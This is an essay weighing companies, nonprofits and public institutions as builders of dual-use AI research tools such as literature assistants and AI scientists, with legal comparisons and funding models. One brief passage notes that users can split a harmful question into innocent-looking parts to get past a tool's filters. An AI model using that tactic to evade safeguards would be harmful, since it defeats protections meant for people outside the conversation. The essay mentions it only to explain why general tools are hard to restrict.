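# Company, Nonprofit or Public Institution: Who Should Build Dual-Use Research Tools

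## What research augmentation tools are and what an organisation's legal form decides

A research augmentation tool is a general-purpose tool that helps people do cognitively demanding research faster, or does part of it for them. The most familiar kind is the literature assistant, which finds and reads scientific papers to answer a question. Other tools analyse data, write code or plan experiments, and the most ambitious combine all of these steps. Companies, nonprofits and public bodies all build them. Who builds them matters because a tool that speeds up a cancer study can also speed up harmful work, and the maker decides who gets the tool, at what price and on what conditions.

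### One question through a literature assistant

Elicit, a literature assistant that began in a nonprofit laboratory and now belongs to a company, offers the sample question "What are the effects of microplastic exposure during pregnancy?" An assistant takes minutes to answer it, while a researcher working by hand would spend days or weeks. The assistant follows roughly the steps that Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe in *MuninAI* for Munin, the assistant they built at Leipzig University.

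The program starts by writing a plan, which is a list of sub-questions. For microplastics, these might be whether the particles reach the placenta, whether exposed mothers have smaller babies, and how much of the evidence comes from mice. It then searches for papers on each sub-question. Elicit searches a pool of more than 138 million papers. Munin gathers about 100 candidates, and a language model screens their abstracts and keeps 25 to 30 for full reading. Screening is the step most likely to fail unnoticed. Keeping an irrelevant paper wastes only one reading, but a relevant paper that the model rejects never appears in the report, and the user cannot tell the omission from a real gap in the literature. Fischer and colleagues therefore set the screener to keep doubtful papers and log a reason for every rejection.

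The program then takes notes from each paper in fixed fields: the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference, and the sub-question it answers. Fixed fields let the software line up all the figures on birth weight, say, and flag two papers that disagree. A single extraction may need splitting further. Ought's *AMA*, a public question session that Elicit's original nonprofit developer held in August 2022, gives the example of asking whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor researchers knew who got the treatment. Ought would break that question into smaller ones, down to whether a particular paragraph states that there was a placebo. A small model can answer that, and a person can check the answer against the text.

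Finally, the program drafts a report from the quotations, section by section, with a source for each claim. A cited claim can still be based on a misreading of its source. Munin's reading component must quote an exact sentence or report that it found nothing, but the developers' own check found that it misinterpreted the quoted sentence in about 9% of its positive answers.

Much of the value of these tools comes from the software around the language model. On 199 literature questions, Fischer and colleagues measured 39% accuracy for the model alone and 87% for the full system. Giving the model only the best-matching passages produced worse results than giving it nothing. The pattern held for a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so a university group can build a useful assistant without a large company's budget. Nonprofits can too. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes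 a Seattle nonprofit's literature assistant, which has a public model, a public index and a corpus of 45 million open-access papers. For this class of tool, at least, the technology does not determine what kind of organisation can build it.

### What an AI scientist adds

An AI scientist is a system that links literature search, hypothesis generation, analysis and sometimes experiments, with little human help. It produces claims of its own, whereas a literature assistant reports what papers contain.

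Kosmos shows the difference. It comes from Edison Scientific, a company with roots in the nonprofit FutureHouse. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, the system launches up to ten tasks that either search the literature or write and run analysis code. It stores the results in a shared record and uses that record to propose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and, on average, reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave the system chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and asked why cooling protects the brain. Its explanation, that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, matched one that a human team had reached but not yet published.

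In a test that Kosmos's own makers designed, expert evaluators judged 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, but only 57.9% for those that combined findings into an interpretation. The system was therefore weakest at the step that sets it apart from a literature assistant.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes another kind of system, The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, runs computational experiments, and then writes and reviews the manuscript.

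Researchers may no longer need purpose-built systems. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep going. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, so the overall quality is unknown. They had earlier built several generations of their own research tools, and concluded that the added structure mostly got in the way. If that holds in other fields, a toolmaker's legal form decides less than it seems to, because anyone with access to a leading general model could do much of the same work without the toolmaker. The model developer's choices about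 access would then matter at least as much as the toolmaker's legal form.

### Dual-use, and why general tools are hard to restrict

Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same function. Suppose a clinic asks a literature assistant which wording of a text message gets the most patients to reply. The assistant finds the trials, extracts the response rates and ranks the wordings. A fraudster could ask the same question and get the same ranking, and the software has no record of what either user does with it.

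Misuse is easier to guard against in a specialised tool than in a general one. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) separates general systems from those that specialise in a field such as chemistry or biology. The maker of a program that only designs proteins can list the proteins it should refuse to design, have specialists check the list, and vet a fairly small circle of customers. No comparable list exists for a general research tool, because its harmful uses are spread across every field. Users can also split a harmful question into parts, each of which may look innocent. A blunt rule, such as refusing all questions about poisons, would also block doctors who need answers to treat a poisoned patient.

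A participant raised this worry in Ought's 2022 session. They said a chess robot would not trouble them much, though they had second thoughts about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that proved more general than expected. But a tool for high-quality reasoning, they said, could help someone plan almost anything, including military robots. Ought agreed that misuse was a concern, but replied that it could monitor and restrict use, and that a tool made for reasoning was unlikely to serve other purposes as well as tools made for those purposes.

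Makers can monitor how a tool is used only while it runs on their own servers. Munin runs on the user's hardware to keep unpublished research on site, so its developers cannot see what other groups ask it. A maker can still control the equipment attached to a tool. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) singles out systems with access to chemistry, biology, automated experiments or cyber tools. It calls for adversarial testing and evaluation before release, and for capability gating, which means withholding particular abilities unless certain conditions are met.

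### Four legal forms

The organisational form, meaning the legal and financial type of the body that builds the tool, determines who makes these decisions about access and whom they answer to.

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs many US companies, the company's directors may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only as far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

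A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. In other respects ordinary company law applies. When an ordinary company sells control, its board must seek the best price reasonably available. In July 2026, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that this rule does not govern PBC directors, because a duty to pursue price alone conflicts with a duty to balance. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2%, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and how much the duty constrains directors in practice is disputed.

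A charitable nonprofit has no owners. Under the nondistribution constraint, it may earn a surplus but may not pay that surplus out to those who control it. It can still charge for its product, pay reasonable salaries and build up reserves. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, explained that donors cannot expect a financial return and that it is difficult or impossible for a nonprofit to offer the shares with which start-ups attract staff. The other guest, Page Hedley, who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, said the public benefits because a nonprofit must put its charitable purpose first, and a state attorney general can take it to court if it does not. Ought told a reader in 2022 that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a successful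 product.

A public institution, such as a state university or national laboratory, is a body that one or more governments fund and ultimately direct. The largest current US effort is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies. The programme centres on a shared platform from the Department of Energy, and AIP reports that the plans for it include AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows. The Department of Energy intends to open parts of the platform to "qualified" researchers and companies, so a government department will decide who qualifies.

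Under US law the usual position is as follows.

| | Ordinary company | PBC | Charitable nonprofit | Public institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the money?** | Investors, lenders, customers | Investors, lenders, customers | Donors, grant-makers, paying users | Taxpayers, through public budgets; sometimes grants and fees |
| **Who may keep a surplus?** | Shareholders | Shareholders | Only the organisation, for its purpose | The state or the institution; no private owner |
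| **Who can replace the leaders?** | Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive | Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive | Usually the board, which also picks its own successors; a court can step in after serious breaches | The government, or a board or officials it appoints |
| **What must it disclose?** | Little if private; accounts and major risks if listed on a stock exchange | The same, plus a report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years | An annual tax return, open to the public, with finances and top salaries | Budgets, and records on request, with exceptions for secrets and some commercial information |
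| **What happens to the assets on closure or sale?** | Shareholders take what creditors leave; in a sale of control the board seeks the best price | Shareholders take what creditors leave; in a sale of control the board balances price against other interests | They, or the proceeds of their sale, stay in charitable use | They stay in public hands unless the law permits a sale |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) raises money, distributes surplus and chooses its leaders in the same way as an ordinary company. Its charter changes what directors may and must consider, but shareholders still appoint the directors and profit from their decisions. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but its board may answer to almost no one unless someone sues. None of these three private forms by itself requires a maker to publish what its tool can do or who uses it. Even a PBC has to send its public benefit report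 only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

British law offers a compromise in the community interest company, which can pay dividends to shareholders. The law caps those dividends and imposes an asset lock, which keeps the remaining assets in community use when the company closes. A US PBC faces neither limit.

Organisations often mix these forms. A nonprofit can own shares in a company, and a university can create a spinout, a new company formed from its staff, technology or intellectual property. Changing form is harder. Delaware, for example, bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so a nonprofit that wants to continue its work as a PBC must find another route, such as selling its technology to a new company.

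People who disagree about who should build research tools tend to disagree about four things. The first is whether investors' money gets better tools to more researchers sooner than grants and public budgets do. The second is whether a maker will keep to its stated mission once investors and customers want something else. The third is how much each kind of maker withholds from outsiders, and whether this secrecy harms science more than it improves safety. The fourth is which kind of maker is more able, and more willing, to turn away dangerous users.

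## The case for building them in a company

The first argument for a company is financial. It can raise capital by selling shares, spend it on a product, and put the revenue into further growth. Two essays make this argument: *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026), by Carol N and Austin for Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a donation platform, and *AI safety needs startups* (2026), by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes for BlueDot, which runs courses and a start-up incubator on AI safety. Both address people who want to found organisations that reduce the risks of AI, but most of the reasoning also applies to research tools. Manifund lists Elicit among the products that help people think and research better and that users will pay for.

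### What investors and customers add

Manifund holds that much of the value of founding an organisation comes from the chance that it becomes very large, which is easier with investors' capital and revenue to reinvest. BlueDot puts venture capital for AI at about $190 billion in 2025, far more than philanthropy offers. The need for capital is greatest for tools that use a lot of computing. *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, predicted that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Its author guessed that venture investors would, on average, supply such sums faster than donors. The post also makes a comparison with solar power, where the early obstacles were scientific and suited universities, while the later ones were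 in manufacturing and suited companies. On that view, the right form of organisation depends on how mature the technology is.

Revenue also gives feedback. A donor-funded nonprofit may go three to twelve months between funding rounds, by Manifund's estimate, and its grant-makers often have to predict what other people will want. A company's customers decide for themselves whether to buy, sometimes within days. BlueDot adds that researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem as long as they persuade grant-makers and colleagues, whereas a company without customers visibly goes bankrupt.

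This feedback is incomplete for a research tool. Users of a literature assistant will cancel if it is slow or if they catch it misreading a source, but not if it wrongly screens out a relevant paper, because they cannot see the omission. Sales therefore reward speed and polish more reliably than completeness. Nonprofits can also get this kind of feedback. Manifund pays for most of its own work with a 5% fee on donations, and it likes the fee because its income falls if people stop finding the platform useful. A nonprofit toolmaker that charged for subscriptions would get much the same signal.

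BlueDot also argues that safety techniques are easier to distribute as products. A researcher who wants a company to adopt a technique for free has to persuade executives of a risk they may not believe in, whereas buying a product is an ordinary budget decision, which large organisations are used to making. BlueDot's historical examples include Volvo, which developed the three-point seat belt and gave away the patent, saving an estimated one million lives. The example shows what a company with good engineers and a strong market position can do for the public, but it is weaker evidence for distribution through sales, because Volvo sacrificed market share by giving up its exclusive right to the belt.

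Companies can also pay staff in shares. Manifund adds that they are freer to pay market salaries without scrutiny, and BlueDot says that a growing product attracts people who would not join a research charity. Austin, one of the two Manifund writers, argues that founders who get rich can also fund the next generation of projects without having to persuade a donor. In the comments on the essay, Ben Stewart of the philanthropic grant-maker Longview agreed that companies reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do, but doubted that a chief executive's pay shows who deserves the credit. He also noted that large nonprofits can pay well, citing the $1.7 million salary of the Gates Foundation's chief executive. Nonprofits still cannot offer a share of the organisation, which matters most to an engineer choosing between a young nonprofit and a young company.

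The last advantage is independence from a small group of funders. A nonprofit in AI safety may lose most of its income when one or two grant-makers change their minds. BlueDot argues that a company that loses one venture investor can turn to many others, provided the business case is strong. But these investors judge a company by its prospects of profit, while the grant-makers judge a nonprofit by its benefit to the world, so none of the investors would fund a tool that helps researchers without making money.

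### The tax break against the chance of growth

Nonprofits have a financial advantage too, because donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. Manifund weighs this against a company's better chance of growing.

A donor who pays 37% tax on the last part of their income can give a nonprofit the full $100 out of $100 of earnings, but would have only $63 left after tax to put into a company. The nonprofit therefore receives 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.59, times as much. Manifund assumes that choosing the company form adds 10 percentage points to the chance of growing tenfold. In the simplest case, the nonprofit has no chance of such growth, and a company that fails to grow stays at size 1. The company's expected size is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, which is more than the nonprofit's 1.59. The two are equal when the company's chance of growing tenfold, p, satisfies 1 + 9p = 1.59, which gives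 about 6.5%.

Manifund says the growth is worth "way more" than the tax deduction. On these figures, the company's expected size is only about 20% larger, and Manifund offers the 10% as an illustration, without evidence. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | Nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest case: the nonprofit has no chance of tenfold growth, the company 10% | 1.59 | 1.90 |
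| The nonprofit has a 10% chance of tenfold growth, the company 20% | 3.02 | 2.80 |
| The company also has a 40% chance of closing with nothing | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| A company that grows tenfold does two-thirds as much good for its size | 1.59 | 1.57 |

Manifund states how much the company form adds to the chance of growing tenfold, but not what the nonprofit's chance is. If the nonprofit could also grow tenfold, its tax advantage would apply to the larger organisation too, at least while donations pay for the growth. If the nonprofit's chance is above about 6%, the company's extra ten percentage points no longer make up for the lost tax deduction.

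The sum also leaves out failure. *There should be more alignment driven startups* (2024), an earlier essay in favour of companies that work on AI safety, tells readers to expect that most will fail and that the few successes will matter a great deal. An extra 31% chance of closing with nothing is enough to cancel the company's lead in the simplest case. An investor who owns shares in many start-ups can afford to go by expected value, because one success pays for the failures, but a commenter on the essay noted that founders often adopt the same appetite for risk with only one company. A university that builds its work around one maker's tool also depends on a single company's survival.

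Size is also a poor measure of benefit. The last row of the table shows the case where a company's work becomes somewhat less useful as it grows, perhaps because it follows the richest customers, and this alone removes its advantage. The problem is worse for a dual-use tool, because a maker with ten times as many users may also have ten times as many people misusing its product. Bankruptcy limits what a venture investor can lose, as Stewart pointed out, but it does not limit harm to outsiders, which the calculation leaves out.

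### Who can pay for the benefit

Manifund concedes the central limit of its argument, which is that a company earns money only from excludable goods, meaning goods it can withhold from people who do not pay, and only from users who have the money. A subscription to a research tool is excludable, but much of the benefit of research is not. How much this matters depends on who uses the tool.

A drug company is close to the ideal customer. If a literature assistant saves its chemists months of reading, the drug company keeps much of the gain through earlier patents and sales, so it will pay a price that reflects the tool's value. The toolmaker quickly learns which features help, but it learns only their value to the drug company. A disease that affects mainly poor people brings in little revenue for the drug company, and so little for the toolmaker. Stewart made the general point that profit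 depends on how much customers can pay, not just whether they can pay, and that those with the most money are seldom those who most need help.

A university laboratory can pay something for a tool, usually out of its grants, but its budget understates what the tool is worth to the world because anyone may use the results it publishes. Manifund calls research for publication a textbook example of a public good and puts it first among the activities that suit nonprofits. A company can still serve laboratories, for instance by charging drug companies more and universities less. This is harder when the two want different things. If a laboratory wants to export every step of the analysis so that others can check it, and a drug company wants its data kept private, the toolmaker has a clear financial reason to build the privacy features first.

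A researcher studying AI risk is the hardest customer to build for. Nearly everyone would benefit from safer AI, including many people not yet born, but they won't pay for her tools. There are also few researchers like her. Andon Labs, a start-up in the field, describes the AI safety market as currently very small, although its founder expects it to grow and sees venture capital as a way to bet on that growth. A general tool helps, since she can use the same assistant that a drug company pays for, but the company selling the tool has little reason to meet needs that its richer customers don't share. For example, if much of the work she follows appears on internet forums and the drug company cares only about journals, the seller has little reason to index the forums.

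AI developers would pay for tools that automate AI safety research, but selling to them raises a dual-use problem. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* worried that such a product would mostly make AI systems more capable. The post's author replied that the company's planned monitor for AI agents was unlikely to advance the most capable systems, because hundreds of people at the AI companies already work on that full-time. This reply is reasonable for a monitor but less so for an AI scientist, because a developer that buys one for safety research can also use it to research stronger models.

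Manifund advises founders to ask who benefits from what they make and whether any of those people can pay. Some beneficiaries of a general research tool, such as drug companies, clearly can. That supports charging them, but it does not settle whether paying should also let them decide what the tool becomes.

### If charitable money becomes plentiful

Part of the argument for companies is that philanthropy is slow and scarce. Manifund expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grant-makers can grow with it. But Stewart, giving his own views rather than Longview's, replied to Carol N and Austin that if that much charitable money is coming, grants should become faster and larger, and founders should spend less time asking for them. He concluded that the coming years might be the best time in history to start an ambitious nonprofit, and a strange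 time to look for investors instead.

He also questioned whether venture capital distributes money more efficiently than philanthropy. By his rough figures, which he got partly from an AI model, venture firms invest $4–8 million a year per employee, while mainstream philanthropic organisations distribute $1–5 million and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, about $5.9 million. If those figures are roughly right, venture capital is bigger mainly because it employs far more people, and philanthropy could hire more people too.

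Austin answered that Manifund's own fundraising had stalled for weeks or months while each potential donor waited to see whether another would pay. Venture investors compete to get into a promising company, and he did not expect donors to start doing the same. He proposed that new organisations should normally be companies, ordinary or PBC, with many small funders buying shares. Large philanthropic bodies would pay afterwards, through prizes and retrospective grants for work that had proved useful. This would partly solve the problem of the AI-risk researcher, because a philanthropist would pay for the benefits that she cannot pay for herself. It would also need people able to judge what a tool had achieved and how much of that to credit to its maker, which Austin admitted is far from trivial.

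Carol N doubted that money was the bottleneck. Grant-makers may hold back because they fear funding harmful or low-quality projects, she wrote, and if so, a larger budget will not make them faster. Stewart agreed the worry was reasonable but saw grounds for optimism. Carol N's answer is the better of the two, but for dual-use tools it is also an argument against companies, because a grant-maker who delays a project for fear of harm is doing a check that a venture investor has little financial reason to do.

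### The charge that safety companies abandon their purpose

The proposal to pursue AI safety through companies predates the 2026 essays. Eric Ho co-founded the recruiting company RippleMatch and left it because he was concerned about catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 he published a list of businesses that might help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. His suggestions included software to test language models, adversarial testing, audits, monitoring and tools for looking inside models. He argued that venture capital would free such organisations from the limits of donor funding and attract a different pool of talent. Ho conceded that any venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success. He advised founders to register as a public benefit corporation and, as far as possible, to earn money in ways that served the mission.

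Apollo Research, which had been weighing the same choice, described in a reply how this could go wrong. An organisation sets out to test the most advanced AI models because they are the most dangerous. It then finds that only a few companies build them, while many others would pay well to have ordinary systems tested. Each move towards the paying work has a plausible excuse, such as the need for growth or talent. By the time the founders notice the change, they have investors who backed the commercial product and staff who only want to build it.

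Apollo Research later became a PBC itself. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing demand for its research and testing, and announced a separate product team and new governance rules meant to hold it to its mission. *The case for AGI safety products*, published alongside the announcement, still raises the earlier worry. Its author thinks such companies are a good idea only where improving the product for customers also improves safety, and would leave theoretical research and most AI governance work to nonprofits or governments. The author also personally worries about motivated reasoning, since people can almost always argue that trading safety for profit will help in the long run.

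Stewart thinks the tension is hard to avoid even for honest founders. Great commercial success usually requires putting profit first, while great public benefit requires putting benefit first, and the same choices seldom lead to both. He argued that a company that does much good but earns little might as well have been a nonprofit. Austin agreed that the biggest companies are not obviously the most beneficial. Manifund also acknowledges that investors may not share a founder's view of revenue as a means to an end, and says that PBC status gives some protection from them but is "definitely not sufficient". In the comments on *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, a reader predicted that investors would eliminate the public benefit of any company big enough to matter. The author replied that this effect did not look especially strong compared with the incentives that nonprofits face.

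When BlueDot's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, one commenter made the charge more bluntly, writing that AI safety companies have a very bad record and almost always end up making things worse, so anyone proposing a new one should have to clear a very high bar. The essay's author replied that the claim was common but rested on too few examples to establish a pattern. The author said Anthropic was the clearest case, having started as a safety company and gone on to speed up the development of advanced AI. But it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The author added that by some estimates the world spends about 250 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that with so little going to safety, it would be a mistake to rule out a whole class of organisation for fear that some will do harm.

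The reply is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which BlueDot grants that many start-ups with a strong safety purpose will drift into work on AI capabilities or into faster-growing markets. BlueDot argues that drift can be healthy, because the original plan may have been bad and customers are good at exposing that. This is persuasive when a toolmaker drops a feature that nobody uses, but much less so when it drops a safeguard, since the people it protects are mostly not customers and can't put pressure on the company by leaving. The author also asked the critics what standard of integrity they would demand of research and advocacy nonprofits, which have harmful incentives of their own.

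## The case for building them in a nonprofit

Users of a research tool cannot see several things about it, including whether its maker has quietly dropped a safeguard. In 1980 the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann built a general theory of nonprofits on this kind of problem. He argued that when buyers cannot judge what they are getting, a seller who may not keep the profit has less reason to cheat them than one who may. A relief charity is the classic case. Someone who pays to feed a stranger abroad will probably never find out whether the food arrived, so she prefers an organisation whose managers could not pocket the money if it didn't. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, because an ordinary contract does not protect the buyer.

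### What users of a research tool cannot check

A literature assistant's accuracy is hard to check, because a chemist could find the papers it missed only by repeating the search by hand. It is even harder for her to check how the maker treats her data. The maker might promise not to train its models on the unpublished results she uploads, but if it broke that promise and the results later improved an answer to a rival, she would have almost no way to trace the leak.

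Safeguards are different because they mainly protect people other than the user. A biologist who asks only harmless questions may never trigger the filter that blocks dangerous ones, so she cannot tell whether it works or even exists. She may even prefer a tool without a filter, since filters sometimes block legitimate questions. A nonprofit's managers have less to gain from cutting the cost of the filter, but their users will not reward them for keeping it. Hansmann's argument therefore applies better to accuracy and data than to the control of harmful use.

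### The nonprofit as a commitment

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns the argument into a simple model. In it, even a completely selfish founder might choose a form that stops her from taking the profits, because the restriction lets her make a believable promise about quality.

In the model, the founder first picks a legal form, then collects the price, and only then decides how good the product will be. Buyers cannot sue over poor quality, because a court cannot verify it. Producing quality q costs c(q), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The founder also suffers a personal loss, b, for each unit by which quality falls short of a benchmark q*, which might be damage to her reputation or a bad conscience.

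The founder of a company keeps every dollar she saves on quality, so she improves the product only until the cost of one more unit of quality, c′(q), equals b, the value she places on preventing the disappointment that unit would avoid. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy a surplus only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter working days, and she values a dollar spent on these at a fraction d of a dollar in cash. Skimping on quality is therefore worth less to her, and she improves the product until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d.

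For example, let c(q) = q²/2, so that one more unit of quality costs q, and let b = 1 and d = 0.5. The company's founder chooses a quality of 1 and the nonprofit's founder chooses 2. The founders are equally selfish, so the difference in quality comes only from the legal form.

Buyers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. In the model they pay z − m(q* − q), where z is the price of a product of benchmark quality q* and m is the amount they deduct for each unit by which quality q falls short of it. Whether the higher price makes up for losing the cash depends on z and m. The table continues the example with a benchmark of 2.

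| Market | Founder's gain from a company | Founder's gain from a nonprofit | Better for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers care little about hidden quality (z = 4, m = 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | Company |
| Buyers care a lot about hidden quality (z = 4, m = 2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Nonprofit |
| Buyers care a lot, but the market is richer (z = 6, m = 2) | 2.5 | 2.0 | Company |

In the second row, the company sells at 2, spends 0.5 and makes a profit of 1.5, from which the founder's private cost of disappointing buyers takes 1. The nonprofit sells at 4, spends 2 and has a surplus of 2, which is worth 1 to its founder. With these values of b, c and d, the nonprofit is the better choice only if m is greater than (z − 1)/q*. A founder therefore still prefers a company when buyers attach little value to what they cannot check, or when the market is so profitable that taking the gains as perquisites would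 waste too much. (Glaeser and Shleifer's formal proposition prints the effect of m the wrong way round, but their discussion and proof agree with the table.)

Whether a research tool belongs in a company or a nonprofit depends roughly on how much its users can pay and whether they can check its results. A program that finds drug candidates for rich customers, who can test each candidate in their own laboratories, belongs in a company. A literature assistant for university groups, who pay modest fees and cannot see what it missed, is better suited to a nonprofit. But a nonprofit's promise not to distribute profits holds only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation and take the profits herself, so it matters that two nonprofits, Ought and FutureHouse, moved their tools into companies.

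Donors strengthen the case for a nonprofit, and they can fund some of the safeguards that users may not pay for, such as a filter against dangerous requests. A gift to a company doesn't change the quality its founder chooses, because she still keeps whatever she saves by skimping. A nonprofit's founder benefits from savings through perquisites, which she values less the more she has. A gift therefore makes her less tempted to skimp, and quality rises even though no contract requires it. This gives a donor who worries about misuse more reason to trust a nonprofit with the money.

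### Is a nonprofit really more trustworthy?

Legal scholars have criticized the contract-failure theory on two grounds. An older critique, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepts that contract failure partly explains why donors use nonprofits, but denies that it explains nonprofits that serve paying customers. On that view, the theory gives more support to building a tool in a nonprofit if the tool is free and funded by donations than if it is sold by subscription. A newer article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. It objects to the theory's central step, which compares what a nonprofit manager and a company manager would each gain personally from cheating.

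Glaeser and Shleifer's model depends on a similar comparison. They assume that disappointing users bothers both founders by the same amount, b. But the founder of a nonprofit that lives on grants may hardly notice when users leave. If that founder minds their disappointment only half as much, b falls to 0.5, b/d falls to 1, and the nonprofit's quality is no better than the company's.

Competition and independent certification can also protect quality, as the nonprofit form is meant to. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that many hospitals are nonprofits while doctors' practices are not, partly because patients can easily switch doctors or get a second opinion. Researchers can switch literature assistants easily too, although competition discourages only the faults they notice. Ordinary companies sell diamonds, but a nonprofit, the Gemological Institute of America, certifies them. A nonprofit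 could likewise test companies' literature assistants for missed papers and publish the scores, which would address much of the worry about accuracy without requiring a nonprofit to build the tool.

### Resolution's reasons for staying independent

Resolution, the most ambitious recent nonprofit in research automation, gives different reasons for choosing that form. Researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, founded it with the alignment start-up Timaeus in June 2026, under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution aims to find grounds for confidence that such a system will be safe. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

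Resolution is building research automation for its own scientists first. People will steer ordinary coding agents as they work on informal mathematics and run experiments, and a model from another developer will check some of the work. Combining theory with experiment helps the scientists catch false progress, since either can expose errors that the other misses. Resolution's founders describe much of this work as mundane, and they are not confident that the automation will be ready in time.

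They could have joined an AI company, which would have given them access to models, security and a view of what the company was training. They stayed outside for two reasons. If their research finds only obstacles to making AI safe, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent short-term work pulls in anyone who joins with a different plan.

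Both are reasons to be independent of the AI companies, but an independent company could act on them too. The nonprofit form matters because the most likely buyers of alignment research are the AI developers, and a company that sold to them would be reluctant to announce that its customers' approach was failing.

Resolution's founders also argue that existing nonprofits in alignment theory are too small to influence how the most advanced models work. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to build on each other's results. The founders first aimed to raise $100–150 million, mostly because automated research uses a lot of computing, and prepared to seek at least ten times more if early work succeeded.

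Security is another reason to build a large organisation. AI developers keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and may be unwilling or unable to share them with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security. A large organisation can spread that cost over many projects, while a small one may have to do without the models. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to a large company. Relying on AI developers for its main research tool would also weaken Resolution's independence, because it may need to criticise them in public.

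By default, Resolution will publish openly and quickly, after a review for dual-use risks. A nonprofit with nothing to sell can decide what to publish on safety grounds, without also considering whether publication would help a competitor. The Arc Institute, another nonprofit, published its genome model Evo 2 openly but left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Resolution would also like to share its automation software with similar groups, but it has not worked out how to do so while meeting the security requirements that developers may set for access to the best models. Those requirements could make a nonprofit nearly as secretive as a company.

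The plan may disadvantage the rest of the field. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution's founders admit they will compete with other new organisations to hire them. The founders do not currently plan to train people who need much mentoring.

### Two nonprofits with tools in wide use

Resolution is too new to judge by results. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle nonprofit behind the openly documented literature assistant described earlier, has a much longer record. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. Its most widely used tool is Semantic Scholar, a free search engine that covers more than 200 million papers. Other toolmakers can use the underlying data, and Elicit, a company, built its own search on it. The index therefore also benefits people who have never visited Ai2's website, including Elicit's customers.

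Ai2 also makes Asta, a set of AI agents for scientific work, and OLMo, a family of language models. It publishes OLMo's training data and code as well as its weights. This addresses Hansmann's problem in a different way, because outsiders who can inspect the data and rerun the training don't have to trust the maker as much. A company could do the same, but it would give its rivals its most valuable asset.

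Allen's fortune paid for most of Ai2's early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia announced a further $152 million for open AI models for science, with $75 million to come from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 can therefore afford to give its tools away, but it relies partly on Nvidia, which has its own interest in more scientists using AI.

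The other example is much narrower. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit that works like a start-up, with a full-time team, a single tool or dataset to build, and a fixed term of about five years. Its supporters designed it for projects too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts such organisations, launched one in 2023 for Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The Lean organisation's first funders included the Simons Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin.

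Lean's users include the mathematicians who maintain a large shared library of checked proofs. Amazon Web Services uses it to verify security software, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean when it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of these users could easily pay for improvements, but Lean is free and open, so they benefit whether or not they pay. That makes it hard for anyone to charge for what Lean provides, so it needs donors. The case for a nonprofit here rests on this need for funding and has little to do with trust, because a small program at Lean's core checks every proof and users need to trust its maker very little.

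### Dependence on a few donors

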